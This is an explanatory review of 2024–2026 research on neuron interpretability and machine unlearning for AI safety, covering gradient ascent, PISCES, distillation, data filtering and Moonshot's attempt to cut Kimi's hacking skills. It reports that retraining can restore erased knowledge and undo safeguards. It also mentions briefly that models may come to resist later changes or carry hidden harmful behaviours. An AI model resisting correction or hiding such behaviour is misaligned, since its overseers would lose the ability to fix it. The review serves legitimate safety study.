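Other researchers have also looked for this kind of recovery. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* examines whether a language model trained on corrupted data recovers its earlier mechanisms when retrained on the original data. *Roots Beneath the Cut*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that concepts removed from image generators by pruning can return.

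The view of neurons behind the 2024 experiment has also been challenged. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

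On this account, much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture is a concept that broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". A list of top words from the end of training could make such a neuron look polysemantic. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

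According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Sparse means that a model needs only a small share of its neurons for any one word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tested this on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions almost unchanged fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest,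 so explaining one of its predictions would mean examining far more neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, give another reason to distrust lists of top words. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both in text about a password-cracking tool, which is called John the Ripper, and in text about the Bible, which concerns the Gospel of John. It would look polysemantic if judged only by the text that activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neuron 4148 may also have had a single function despite its mixed list of words, since Lo and colleagues looked only at what activated it.

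The comparison is limited because the 2026 studies examine neurons inside each layer's MLP, while Lo and colleagues probably ranked and pruned a different kind of unit. The 768 units per layer in their DistilBERT experiment match the length of the list of numbers each layer passes to the next, whereas the model's MLPs have 3,072 neurons per layer. The pruned units may be more mixed than MLP neurons even if Cammarata is right.

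Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) gives some support to the general idea of priming. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Their examples were models fine-tuned to have hidden or harmful behaviours, so the findings don't show which neurons take over after pruning.

If most neurons have one main function, researchers might be able to remove a concept without deleting much of the model. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent related concepts, so removing enough of them to erase the fact could damage other knowledge.

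## 2025 and 2026: What unlearning can and cannot do for AI safety

Permanently erasing a chosen set of facts from a model might still leave it dangerous. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous abilities often come from combinations of harmless knowledge, which a developer cannot remove without making the model much less useful. Barez conceived and led the project and wrote most of the paper, which surveys other groups' work and reports no new experiments.

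### The goal and three ways to pursue it

The developer starts with a forget set, a collection of examples of the knowledge or behaviour to remove. Unlearning fails if the model still contains the knowledge but doesn't output it, or if the model gets worse at unrelated tasks.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Training normally lowers a loss that measures how improbable the model finds the right answer, and gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set:

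loss = −ln p(answer | question), averaged over the forget set

If a model asked for the capital of Peru gives "Lima" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If gradient ascent cuts the probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.303. But this loss measures the response to only one wording of one question. The model might still answer "Lima" when asked where Peru's president lives, and it might still place Lima on the Pacific coast.

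The loss also has no upper limit, so training keeps changing the weights long after the answer has become unlikely. At a probability of 0.01, for example, the loss is 4.605 and can still rise. Barez and colleagues report that gradient ascent also tends to damage unrelated knowledge. Developers therefore often add a second loss that penalises changes on text the model should still handle well.

Representation misdirection changes the activations instead. In one version, training pushes the activations after the eighth layer towards fixed random numbers whenever the text is hazardous, so later layers receive little usable information. However, one analysis cited in the paper found that much of the effect came from this noise rather than from removing the knowledge.

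Model editing changes only the parts of a model that hold the knowledge. Lo and colleagues' pruning was a crude form of it. Editing can leave most of the model untouched, but only if researchers find the right parts.

### Why removing facts may not remove an ability

Barez and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between knowledge and capabilities. A fact may appear in a small number of documents, which a developer can collect into a forget set. A capability, such as breaking into computer systems, draws on programming, an understanding of networks and general reasoning. A developer could remove every document about known attacks, and the model might still work out an attack from the knowledge it retained. Removing its programming knowledge as well would prevent this, but the model would no longer be useful as a coding assistant.

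Defenders also need much of the same knowledge. A security engineer has to know how a flaw could be exploited in order to fix it. Whether an answer is dangerous therefore depends on who is asking, but unlearning removes it for everyone. Unlearning may also weaken the model's own safeguards, since a model that can't recognise a security flaw may write one into a program or fail to detect that a request is harmful.

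The paper therefore concludes that unlearning suits data removal better than capability control. A company that must delete someone's personal details knows exactly what to target. Even then, current tests offer only probabilistic evidence that the details are gone, whereas privacy law treats deletion as all or nothing.

The argument that a model can rebuild lost capabilities seems strongest for skills like programming, where a capable model can derive a lot from general principles. It is weaker for facts discovered by experiment, such as laboratory measurements, which reasoning alone may not recover. How much a model can rebuild probably also depends on how well it reasons, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

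### Which of the claims have experiments behind them

The claim that unlearned models relearn easily has the best support. In Deeb and Roger's retraining test, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to 88% of its original level, so much of the information must still have been in the weights. They also found that tests may overestimate robustness when researchers remove facts they taught the model by fine-tuning, rather than knowledge from its original training.

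There is also good evidence that common tests miss retained knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite several studies that extracted supposedly removed knowledge through unusual prompts or by examining a model's internals. They want evaluations to cover rephrased questions, unrelated abilities, computing requirements, deliberate attacks and relearning. Even a model that passed all of these might rebuild the removed capability in a way the tests did not cover.

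Repeated unlearning is a problem because each removal starts from a model that earlier removals have already damaged. If, hypothetically, each removal reduced performance by 1%, 50 removals would leave about 60% of the original. The survey cites work on cumulative damage but doesn't estimate its size for safety uses.

The paper also warns that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect, and that repeated unlearning and retraining might make a model resist later changes. It cites no experiment showing either. It cites Lo and colleagues for the claim that models may develop compensatory behaviours that create new safety risks, but the models in that study only regained the ability to label names. These risks are reasonable to test for, though the cited evidence doesn't establish that unlearning makes models more dangerous.

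### Editing a concept out of the weights

Barez also co-authored an attempt at more precise removal. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduce a method called PISCES, which edits what each neuron contributes to the model. A layer's MLP produces

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where a is a neuron's activation and v is a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to split each v into features, then look for features that make words about the target concept more or less likely. For Harry Potter, these might be the names of characters. After checking the features by hand, they set them to negative values wherever they are strong, rebuild v and put it back into the model.

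The researchers erased eleven concepts, including golf, guns and uranium, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They then retrained the models on text about each concept, excluding passages that answered the test questions. The table gives scores as a percentage of the original model's. MEMIT is an older method for editing individual facts.

| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
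|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, representation misdirection | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama, representation misdirection | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

On Llama, PISCES and representation misdirection looked almost identical until retraining, when the difference became large. A developer who tested only the freshly edited models would have missed this difference. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES, but it cut the model's general knowledge score by over 40%, so its resistance may just reflect heavy damage.

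PISCES is an improvement, but Llama's score still rose from 7.7% to 65.4% after training on text that didn't contain the answers. The method also depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the concept. PISCES did well on golf and baseball but worse on uranium, the closest of the three to the knowledge that worries safety researchers.

### Starting again with new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it never had some knowledge is as hard to retrain as one that never had it. They trained a small model (100 million parameters) on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost indistinguishable on both English and Korean text.

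When the researchers retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, was about as slow as the English-only model. The results were similar when the removed skill was multiplication and division. The pruning experiment lacked this kind of comparison, which shows that a model can match the outputs of one that never learned a skill and still have weights that make the skill easy to relearn.

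Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. Lee and colleagues propose suppressing the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilling the result into a new network. The new network learns what the old one does, without inheriting the weights that made relearning easy. To save computing power, they also tried damaging the old weights only partly before distillation:

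new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.212. A higher α removes more of the old network, which makes relearning harder but means the repair takes more computation. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

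That is still a lot of computation for a method meant to avoid retraining, although many developers distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run. The results were also weaker on Gemma 2 and a standard set of questions related to biological and cyber weapons. The method made relearning harder, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

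Filtering the training data avoids the problem by keeping the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Three of the researchers, including Casper, had also worked on the open-problems paper. The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep some harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

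The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened the post-training safeguard used for comparison, but it did not affect the filtered models.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information, and did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that scrambles activations on hazardous text reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. This fits the distinction between knowledge and capabilities, since the models lacked the facts but could still read and reason.

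O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why filtering out toxic text has worked less well in other studies. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. Their models were also weak by current standards, and a more capable model might infer more of what the filter removed. Before filtering, the models scored only about 50% on the standard biology test, where choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%. The researchers therefore used harder versions of the test for their main results.

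### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

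The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of that improvement may have come from better programming and reasoning, which would make it a good example of a dangerous capability arising from useful ones.

The case doesn't prove this, because the new model wasn't built from scratch. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes it as having the same base as K3 and differing mainly in its later training. It could therefore have kept what K3 had learned about attacks, which was a fair amount. In a British and American government evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The filter may also have missed relevant material.

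Moonshot also had a modest aim, which was to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. The cut worked by that standard, though the released model is still very good at hacking.

### Training models so that later changes are cleaner

Barez's 2026 papers study an earlier stage, when a model first organises what it learns. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, including Barez, 2026) tests whether the order of the training data affects how precisely developers can later suppress one behaviour. The researchers trained tiny two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. The models had to work out which rule applied from a few solved examples.

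Some models trained on an even mix of the two tasks throughout. Others started with a mix that was 90% one task and gradually moved to an even mix. All 100 models with the uneven start learned to solve new examples of both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 that had an even mix throughout.

The researchers then trained the successful models to refuse one task and still do the other. Models from the even mix often refused both for a while, but those with the uneven start rarely did. To find out why, the researchers disabled the attention block in the second layer. In the models with the uneven start, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last. In the models from the even mix, it fell to 52% on the first and 43% on the last. The uneven start had apparently led the models to handle the two tasks in largely separate parts, so changing one was less likely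 to disturb the other.

A second experiment used invented profiles of people, with rules such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". Some models were trained on a constant share of rule-breaking profiles, and others on few at first and more later. After fine-tuning on profiles that followed the rules, both groups almost never broke them when writing freely. But prompts designed to trigger a particular rule exposed more violations in the models trained on a constant share.

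These results suggest a way to reduce the side effects that make unlearning difficult. But Bruijns and colleagues trained their models to refuse a task, which is different from removing their ability to do it. They also acknowledge that the effect may not carry over to large models, which learn many overlapping skills at once. A developer would have to decide early which skills to keep apart, and that is hard when the same programming knowledge is useful for both attack and defence.

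*Position* (Biderman, Khan et al., ICML 2026), which Barez co-wrote, makes the general case for studying training. It compares current practice to a film crew that leaves its mistakes for the editors to fix. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 kept drawing chief executives as white men, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the underlying bias in place.

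The paper proposes that researchers learn to predict a model's properties from its training setup, then to intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Prediction already works fairly well for a model's overall loss, but much less well for its biases or safety. The paper also cites a study of memorised text in which over half of the interventions that reproduced the text relied only on general language components. This may explain why attempts to remove such text often make the whole model worse.

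Biderman and colleagues cite Lo and colleagues' experiment among the studies showing that safety fine-tuning is fragile, but the experiment involved no safety fine-tuning, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The broader claim doesn't depend on it, since other studies have shown that harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training.

The paper also answers the objection that companies are releasing models now and can't wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary and want better training methods, including the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, to supplement them. This seems right, because changes to training only help with dangers that developers foresee. If someone discovers a new danger after a model is finished, the developer has to retrain it at great expense or rely on unlearning and other safeguards. If the weights are already public,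 even a perfect fix won't reach the copies that people have downloaded.
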